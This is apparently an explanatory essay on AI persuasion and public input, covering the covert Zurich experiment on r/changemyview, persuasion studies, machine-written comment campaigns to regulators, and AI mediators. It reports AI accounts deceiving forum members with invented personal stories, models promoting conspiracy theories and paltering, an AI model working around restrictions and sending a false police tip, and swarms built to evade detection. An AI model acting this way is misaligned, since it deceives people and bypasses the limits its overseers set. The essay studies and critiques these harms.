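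The comparison also depends on the human baseline of 2.7%, which averages over every direct reply, including one-line remarks and replies that arrived after the poster had stopped reading. Each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates and was usually posted within an hour. The researchers say their results hold when they control for how quickly a comment arrived, and the comparison with experts partly addresses concerns about the baseline. But people also commented on posts about recent news, which the AI skipped, so the two groups did not have quite the same task.

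Willison raises the more basic objection that the experiment may show only an advantage for debaters who are free to invent a past, whether they are humans or machines. A fair test would also have needed human debaters who were allowed to lie about their past.

The posters had also asked for counterarguments, and many gave deltas for modest changes. In the draft's example, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta to a commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored". Persuading a poster in this way is very different from converting a voter who never asked to be persuaded.

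Still, the researchers were probably right that AI out-argues most people in writing, because later experiments with willing participants found the same.

### Defence and objections

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They said that people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views, that the research team had checked every comment, and that the question was too important to leave unstudied, even if studying it meant breaking the rules. In the draft, they warned that malicious groups could use the same methods to sway elections, and urged platforms to build better detection.

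The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that nobody had to experiment on unwilling people to learn this. OpenAI, for example, had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The moderators also objected that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to it. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that the moderators gladly help researchers who ask first.

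A downloaded copy cannot answer every question, because a paid rater who reads an old post does not hold the view being debated. The researchers were right that little evidence existed from real discussions, but they could have sought consent without ruining the experiment. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The reader expected them to say no, but thought this was a poor reason not to ask. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service to the researchers, so people are entitled to know about the risks even when these are low.

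The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

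Reddit responded more severely, banning the accounts and threatening legal action. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they apologised again and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

### What does the persuading?

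Profiling the posters seems to have helped very little. Each condition covered about 160 posts, so the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% amounts to about two deltas. Larger experiments also find small effects from profiling. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The models shifted opinion by about 9 points on average, and giving them information about the person added less than half a point.

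*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) provides some contrary evidence from 900 people who debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. But this study was far smaller, and its estimate is imprecise.

The number of factual claims mattered much more. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically, did worse than those given only the instruction to persuade.

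Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy dropped a little but it became no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of good ones.

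Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the same explanation against skilled opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still lost. But when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

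However, speed probably helped the AI less within any one r/changemyview thread than it does in live chat, because nobody on the forum has to answer within 95 seconds. A determined person can spend an evening writing 226 words, the median length of the Zurich comments. The AI's advantage was that it could keep writing new, detailed replies to one post after another for four months, which no volunteer could do.

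Most of the effect also wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a delta awarded on the day of the discussion is weak evidence of what the poster will think a year later.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones, using 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking system rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

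| Model | Arguing for the theory: rise in belief (points out of 100) | Arguing against it: fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Arguing against a conspiracy theory was no more persuasive on average than arguing for one until the researchers instructed the model to be truthful. However, arguing against a theory was more likely to change someone's belief by 40 points or more. In a further experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories effectively when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in it fell by 14 points. So developers can build in a preference for the truth, but most of them had not done so.

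Even the model that had to be accurate raised belief in false theories somewhat. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out context. So the Zurich prompt's ban on lying "about facts" would have been a weak safeguard even without the invented personas. A second conversation that corrected the false claims undid the damage, at least straight away, and left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. On r/changemyview, though, no correction came until the experiment was over.

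### Is a good argument good whoever makes it?

Another commenter at Retraction Watch asked why it should matter that an AI wrote the comments, since the effect came from the words and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. That seems right for some arguments. One Zurich comment argued that America's size does not rule out good public transport, because China and Russia have excellent railways. A reader can check the claim about railways, and the argument is as good as it would be if an engineer had made it.

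Personal testimony is different because readers cannot check it. Another account wrote that its wife's parents had come from El Salvador and that her family had never voted Republican, but that almost all of them wanted tight immigration control. These people did not exist, so the story was not evidence of how immigrants think. Human members sometimes invent relatives too, and nobody knows how often, but readers could reasonably assume that most strangers would not go to that trouble to win a debate. That assumption fails for a system that is allowed to invent relatives every time.

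Many arguments that look checkable depend on trust in practice. Someone who reads 37 factual claims in 15 minutes will look up two or three at most, and has to trust that the writer chose the rest honestly. Readers are poor at telling when that trust is misplaced. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

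Language models also produce the usual signs of good faith very easily. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to political posts from r/changemyview. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the paper's title, whereas human comments that won deltas seldom did. Paid raters thought the AI reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of comparisons, although they were guessing how someone else would react. A person who writes "I understand your perspective" at least claims to have made an effort, but readers learn nothing from the phrase when a model opens nearly every reply that way.

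A poster who replies to a human commenter might change that person's mind, even on r/changemyview, where the rules put commenters on the opposing side and some may only half believe what they argue. The Zurich accounts, however, were going to argue against the next post whatever replies they received.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI saw little point in arguing, because they thought its position was fixed. They argued back less and, as a result, were persuaded more.

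If the same holds on r/changemyview, hiding the AI made it slightly less persuasive and led posters to write rebuttals to a person who did not exist. Labelling AI comments, the usual remedy, would let readers know to discount the personal stories, but it might also make them less inclined to argue with the rest. People may argue harder over abortion than over exercise, so the effect could be smaller on the topics that matter most.

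### How moderators repair broken norms

Forums had to deal with insincere people long before language models. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) draws on 32 interviews with Reddit moderators who together look after 123 forums. Discussions routinely break norms of civility and rationality, even when they end well. Moderators maintain quality by issuing warnings and temporary bans and seeing whether people change their behavior, a process Heitmayer calls norm repair. The moderators use "bad faith" to mean repeatedly refusing to make such repairs, and they will exclude people for it even when doing so somewhat compromises the ideal that everyone should have an equal say.

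Moderators act on behaviour they can see, so an account that stays polite, cites its sources and concedes a point before rebutting the next one gives them nothing to correct. The Zurich researchers reported that no member suggested AI had written the researchers' comments, and took this as a sign of how well such accounts blend in. But the forum's Rule 3, which helps members assume good faith in each other, also protects impostors by discouraging members from voicing that suspicion. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule would not stop people from discussing the fake accounts in that thread.

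Warnings and bans also depend on the offender wanting to stay, and losing one account means little to researchers who have others. Reddit had already removed most of the 34 accounts for violating its terms of service, and only 13 were still active when the moderators went public. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit banned the rest only after the moderators complained, if it could detect some of the accounts during the study.

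The moderators got redress only by complaining to the university behind the experiment. The warning, the second apology and the decision not to publish all followed that complaint. This was possible because the researchers had identified themselves and worked for an institution with an ethics committee and a reputation to protect. A firm that sold persuasion to political campaigns would have had no reason to write to the moderators, and its accounts might still be persuading users in the forum.

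Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Nobody seems to have measured whether members have since posted less or become slower to change their minds, so lasting harm to the forum is plausible but unproven. It is clearer that volunteers have more work, because they now have to look for bots as well as trolls.

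## Machine-written submissions to public bodies

Before a US agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone who sends them. City councils and regional boards take public comments too. Officials don't have to do what most commenters ask, but they can learn several things from the comments, and the harm a fake comment does depends on what the officials hoped to learn.

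### What officials learn from comments

Comments can supply facts. Suppose a city plans to require electric water heaters, and a plumber writes that they will not fit in the cupboards of older flats. Officials can send someone to measure a few cupboards, but they cannot check every such report, and they believe this one mainly because a plumber wrote it. The comment is therefore worth very little if the plumber does not exist.

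The merit of a reason depends less on who wrote it, as with the railway argument on r/changemyview. But officials also want to know which reasons people actually hold. If they redraft a rule to meet an objection nobody has, they may weaken the rule without winning anyone over.

Officials also use comments to judge how many people care about a rule and how strongly, which requires the authors to be real and sincere. Comments were never a good measure of public opinion, because people who write to agencies differ from people who don't. Still, a letter that took an hour to write showed that its author cared enough to spend the hour. A form letter sent with one click shows less. If software sends a letter in the name of a person who has never seen it, the letter shows only that somebody paid for the software.

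### The net-neutrality docket

Fake comments were a problem before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

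The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of these comments. Its contractors had promised to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all the comments they delivered carried the names of people who had not agreed to them. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this. On the other side, a 19-year-old student sent 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, using software that made up names and addresses. The Attorney General later fined some of the contractors, but Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) called the fines too light.

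The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two, on party lines, so the comments probably changed little. People could still learn something from them, because most of the fakes were crude copies. In 2018 Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, set the form letters aside and found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 uniquely worded comments opposed the repeal.

Language models have made that filter much less useful. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write 1,001 differently worded comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all comments submitted. Weiss asked people to tell the generated comments from human ones, and they did no better than guessing. He then withdrew the generated comments.

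### The South Coast campaign

The best-known case since then concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, heat pumps were to reach 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. On 6 June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 not to approve them, according to the agency's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*.

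Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, though most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times revealed in February 2026 that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm that represents the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's question about who had paid.

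Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described their method in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. The company contacted more than half a million people from its database and asked them to write to the agency. Halfway through, the agency amended the rules, and its staff objected that the emails were about the old version. The company then ran a second round, which produced three times as many emails. If this account is true, about 4% of the people contacted sent a message, which is not implausible when sending one takes little effort.

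AI's role in the campaign is much less clear than the newspaper's headline suggests. CiviClick does sell tools for writing such emails, and Futurism reports that the features it advertises include an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" wording. CiviClick's *Winning at the Statehouse* promotes personalised emails on the grounds that legislative staff count a thousand identical ones as a single data point, whereas a hundred personalised ones often move a vote. Clevinger also boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in this campaign, but he told Takemura that the company had not used AI for it. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the emails that would show whether it had.

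The evidence that names were forged is better, but still thin. The agency contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of all named senders who knew nothing could be from about 15% to 95%. They probably were not, because people whose names were misused had more reason to reply, and people who clicked a button months earlier may have forgotten.

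Agency staff noticed other oddities in the emails. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, though a mailing platform might also send genuine messages this way.

People repeating the story soon dropped these uncertainties. A coalition of California cities and counties wrote to state legislators that a consultant had "used AI tools to generate" the 20,000 emails and that "many" of the people contacted had denied knowledge of them, although only three had done so. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill that the affair helped to inspire.

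Two other campaigns make forgery more plausible. In North Carolina, where CiviClick ran a campaign for a gas pipeline, two county commissioners answered emails sent in constituents' names. The constituents replied that they had not written and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Around San Francisco, ten people named in emailed comments as opponents of air-quality rules told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them. Those emails came through Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI.

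Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for at least 85 such letters, and that the regulator's staff later recommended delaying its water-heater rule by a year. In the quarter when the council campaigned against the rule, it received about $150,000 from Chevron, one of its members, but it did not explain what the money was for.

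### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the South Coast agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but staff whose rule had failed after nearly two years' work may have preferred this explanation to others. Klink said that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but in what was effectively an advertisement for CiviClick.

The board also faced a lot of other pressure. Klink himself counts almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. The local US Attorney had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of them objected to the cost. One member who voted no also cited the cost in a statement from his office, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in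 the Coachella Valley* (2025). His concern could have come from the emails, but it could also have come from a mayor or his own heating bills.

The vote was close enough for a modest influence to matter. Two changed votes would have passed the rules and one would have produced a tie, so Clevinger's statement that "we won by one vote" is not quite right. Two members might have voted differently without the emails, but no public record shows that they would have.

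The campaign may also have had an effect before the vote. Keith (2025) explains in *May 2025 Agency Updates*, a memo from the agency to local governments, that staff had revised the rules to address public concerns about consumer choice and cost. Staff may have mistaken the first round of emails for some of that public concern. This is also an inference, but if it is right, the campaign helped shape the rules in a way that the final vote doesn't show.

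The South Coast case is evidence that a public body had no good way to find out who was writing to it. It is a poor example of an AI agent deceiving a government, because people planned the campaign and chose the targets, and ordinary mailing software could have done the rest. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators asked for a formal investigation. None had begun by mid-March 2026.

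### A false tip that nobody wanted to send

An AI model can send a false submission to a public body even when no person intends to deceive. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. No one the model was acting for had anything to gain from misleading the police. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped.

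The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of such actions minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their complaint seems fair, because a more plausible tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person for two months. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

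Investigators who suspect a false report usually look for a motive, and here there was none. A tip line also has to accept anonymous reports from frightened people, so it can't easily require proof of who is writing.

### Manufactured consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), published in *Science* by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, describes groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adjust to people's responses with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents. Filters that look for copied text or synchronised posting would miss them, because each agent writes differently and behaves like a person. The agents could join communities, learn what their members care about and test which messages work. Members would then see many apparently independent people agreeing, and take this as evidence of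 what people like themselves believe.

The argument depends on the word "independent". Suppose each of n comments gives a rough reading of public opinion, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Together they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent comments. With 20,000 comments and a ρ of only 0.01, this comes to about 100. If one principal dictated all of them, ρ is 1 and they are worth a single comment. A swarm works by making a ρ near 1 look like a ρ near 0.

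Evidence from real settings supports some steps of the argument. The Zurich accounts on Reddit passed for people among the forum's members for four months, although Reddit itself removed most of them. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. They found the accounts because some had posted ChatGPT refusals that identified the text as an AI's, so a more careful operator might have escaped notice.

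Officials are not much better at noticing machine-written text. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators letters written either by students or by GPT-3, a later OpenAI model than the one Weiss used. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters than for the students' letters.

Field evidence that does not involve AI also suggests that apparent agreement influences people. Lev Muchnik and colleagues (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news website one fake upvote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no such lasting effect because other users corrected it. People may therefore resist a manufactured consensus in some directions, and rating a stranger's comment is a much smaller matter than changing one's politics.

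The evidence is weakest for agents that coordinate among themselves and improve their tactics as they go, the two features that would make a swarm new. Most of that evidence comes from simulations. The Zurich accounts did not coordinate with each other or improve their tactics, and consultants ran the South Coast campaign. A successful swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring, but it is also not a reason to believe that swarms are already at work.

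### Whom would the remedies exclude?

Under a California statute signed on 30 September 2026, an AI system does not count as a "person" or "member of the public" entitled to take part in rulemaking and public meetings (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they do not send many more than an ordinary person would. The statute also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

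If CiviClick really used no AI, this ban would not cover the South Coast emails, even if every name on them was forged. It also would not cover an accident like the Philadelphia tip, because it applies only to people who act knowingly. Another California law, which the California State Assembly lists as signed in July 2026, seems better suited. It forbids organisations that employ lobbyists from using a person's name without permission in messages to state officials, whatever technology they use. But it may not cover messages to a regional board like South Coast's.

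A more basic problem with screening comments for AI is that a detector can at best show that a machine helped with the wording, while officials need to know whether a real person endorses the comment. It would flag comments from a disabled resident who dictates to a chatbot or an immigrant who uses one to correct her English, but pass a forged letter written by a human copywriter. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the California bill partly because officials might have to interrogate members of the public to find out whether they had used AI.

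To catch forged submissions, an agency could email every sender a link and count only the messages they confirm. This would probably have caught the messages sent to South Coast in the names of three people who didn't know about them. But an AI agent can open an email account and click a link, so to stop a determined operator, the agency would have to ask for stronger proof of identity, such as an official document.

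Identity checks would exclude people without identity documents, and would deter tenants who fear their landlord or workers who fear their employer. California's law on local meetings currently lets people comment under an alias. Identity checks would also not reveal who paid for a campaign. Officials would learn more about the South Coast emails if organised campaigns had to name their funders. This would place less of a burden on individuals, though small groups whose donors fear being named might not take part.

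Random samples measure public opinion better than counts of submissions do. Even if every South Coast email was genuine, the senders made up about one in 850 residents, and a consultant had chosen whom to approach. A survey of 400 randomly chosen residents would estimate the share who oppose a rule to within about five percentage points, if everyone answered. AI agents could not add themselves to the sample, although they might still fill in an online questionnaire for the people selected.

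But a sample leaves out nearly everyone, including people with rare knowledge or an unusual amount to lose. If 5,000 people in the region install gas heaters for a living, a sample of 400 has only about a one-in-nine chance of including any of them. People who are busy or distrust the government also tend not to answer, and only 3% of the people the South Coast agency contacted answered.

Officials could instead stop counting comments and weigh the reasons in them. Twenty thousand emails may contain only a dozen distinct arguments, and the agency could answer each argument once. A campaign would then gain nothing by sending more emails. American law already requires something close to this, since federal agencies must base their decisions on reasons. However, some agencies now use AI to sort comments. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026),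 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, which makes counting easier.

An agency that weighs submissions by their reasons favours people who argue well. If a pensioner writes only "I can't afford this" and others have already said the same, her letter adds no new argument, but it matters whether ten households or a million are in her position. AI could help her explain herself, and it could equally help people who already have lawyers produce more arguments than anyone can answer. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes the letter. Its founders say they built it after spending hundreds of hours on their own planning dispute, so it may well help people who have good objections and little time. But each letter can raise a legitimate point, so staff must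 read them all.

Small public bodies may find reading the submissions the hardest part. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, described a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 or more comments two days before a meeting. That would be a case of drift, much like that of the council that had promised to answer every letter.

No single remedy replaces everything that comments used to provide, so an agency may need several. South Coast could have surveyed a random sample about the cost of heat pumps, read the emails only for arguments its staff had missed, and telephoned the few people whose comments mattered because of who they said they were. Those people, such as a plumber who reports that the heaters do not fit, should be willing to take a call.

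## AI mediators in citizen deliberation

The Zurich researchers built their system to win arguments and hid from Reddit users that it was a machine. An AI system that openly helps people agree with each other is a useful comparison. It should cause much less harm if the problem is the goal developers give a system, but not if people deliberate worse whenever AI takes part.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The researchers disclosed to participants that an algorithm wrote the statements they were rating. The system has less freedom than most AI agents because it only writes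 text and people vote on what it writes.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Up to five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other. The system deals with each of them privately, as some human mediators do:

1. Each person writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
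3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners.
5. The people rank these winning statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each person writes a critique of that statement. The system writes revised versions, the group ranks them, and everyone says whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one.

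One question takes about 15 minutes.

The second model learned from earlier participants' rankings. It gives every candidate a score for every person, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one to the other. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the chance that the person prefers the first statement is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

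Suppose Ana, Ben and their neighbour Carla are considering whether to close the high street to cars. Ben runs a carpet shop there. The system has written three candidates: "close the street", "close it on Saturdays, with reasonable access for businesses" and "leave it open". It predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close | Saturdays | Open |
| Ben | Open | Saturdays | Close |
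| Carla | Saturdays | Close | Open |

Each statement is ranked first once, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The system uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Ben and Carla prefer "Saturdays" to "Close", and Ana and Carla prefer it to "Open", so "Saturdays" wins both comparisons by two to one and is the overall winner.

Sometimes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. It also keeps near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model writes 16 similar statements. Because the method uses only the order of people's preferences, Ben gains nothing by saying how much he hates the closure.

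### What the first experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults, most of whom the researchers recruited through an online platform in 2023. In one experiment, the researchers randomly chose a mediator from each of 75 six-person groups and offered that person a large bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but the researchers still found stronger endorsement for them after controlling for length.

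This is a modest win over amateurs, and gives little evidence of how the machine compares with professional mediators. The paper's summary also reports greater "perceived fairness" for the machine among outside judges. But these judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. They did rate the machine's statements as clearer and more informative.

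Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80% minus 20%). This score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five groups. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

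In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change. Nobody could reply to anybody, so this isn't much like a discussion, although the paper describes it as a direct exchange of views. Opinions did converge in the rounds where a human mediator beat the machine. This exploratory result suggests that mediation brings people together whether a human or a machine does it, and that the machine's main advantage is being fast and cheap.

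Critiques increased the weight of minority opinions in the statements. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority, and the first statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 0.29. This rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Members preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and had no expert witnesses. Agreement rose here too. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

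These early results come from a language model that is now several generations out of date, and the researchers measured opinions immediately after the sessions.

### Later trials

No independent team seems to have rerun these experiments. Later studies have tested related designs or reanalysed the data, but Michiel Bakker, one of the 2024 paper's two lead authors, co-authored the most relevant ones.

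The largest of these studies used AI only before the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid. For seven minutes beforehand, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

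The groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index, which scores speeches for giving reasons and showing respect. About 62% of them did better than the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot helped most in groups whose members disagreed and had no noticeable effect when everyone was on the same side.

One weakness of the trial is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have favored a style that the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another Google model and against human judgments of 108 messages, which partly addresses this concern. With that reservation, the trial is evidence against the idea that AI harms deliberation merely by taking part. This AI was not arguing for a position, everyone knew it was there, and people argued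 slightly better afterwards.

In the trial, opinions moved closer together even in the video groups, whose members simply talked. The unmediated groups in the 2024 Habermas Machine experiments may therefore have failed to converge because they could not talk, rather than because they lacked a mediator. This is only a guess, since the two studies measured convergence differently. Still, a fair test of the machine should include groups that hold an ordinary conversation.

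### The case for deliberation at scale

A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members, and it needs venues, trained facilitators and several weekends. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI could extend a similar process to tens of thousands of people. It could prompt people to reflect, summarise their contributions and keep the discussion civil. Each extra participant would then require computing time instead of a facilitator's time.

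They prefer systems that discover agreement to systems that generate it. On the platform Pol.is, for example, people vote on each other's short statements, and software finds the ones that opposing camps both support. A system that writes the consensus risks replacing the deliberation. By this standard the Habermas Machine is the riskier kind, but the distinction is blurry because it generates its statements from what members wrote.

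Enríquez and colleagues also warn that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning, and that a system can produce consensus without deliberation, and so without the learning that makes agreement worth having. They would therefore judge these systems by the quality of deliberation rather than by users' satisfaction, since users often prefer being told they are right. They concede that the evidence so far comes from carefully designed settings.

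*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay by the Habermas Machine's developers, says that maximising endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements. It suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and then among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But an important point that few residents raise could disappear in any of the three rounds of summarising between a resident's opinion and the final text.

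The people who join a deliberation facilitated by AI may also be unrepresentative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-facilitated assembly on AI policy could therefore miss many of the people with the strongest objections to AI.

### AI agents as representatives

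An AI mediator saves organisers time, but participants must still read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes that people send AI representatives to deliberate for them.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried this with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

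- **Direct discussion:** the participant argued with four AI agents that played other citizens.
- **Representative:** an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant, took account of four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

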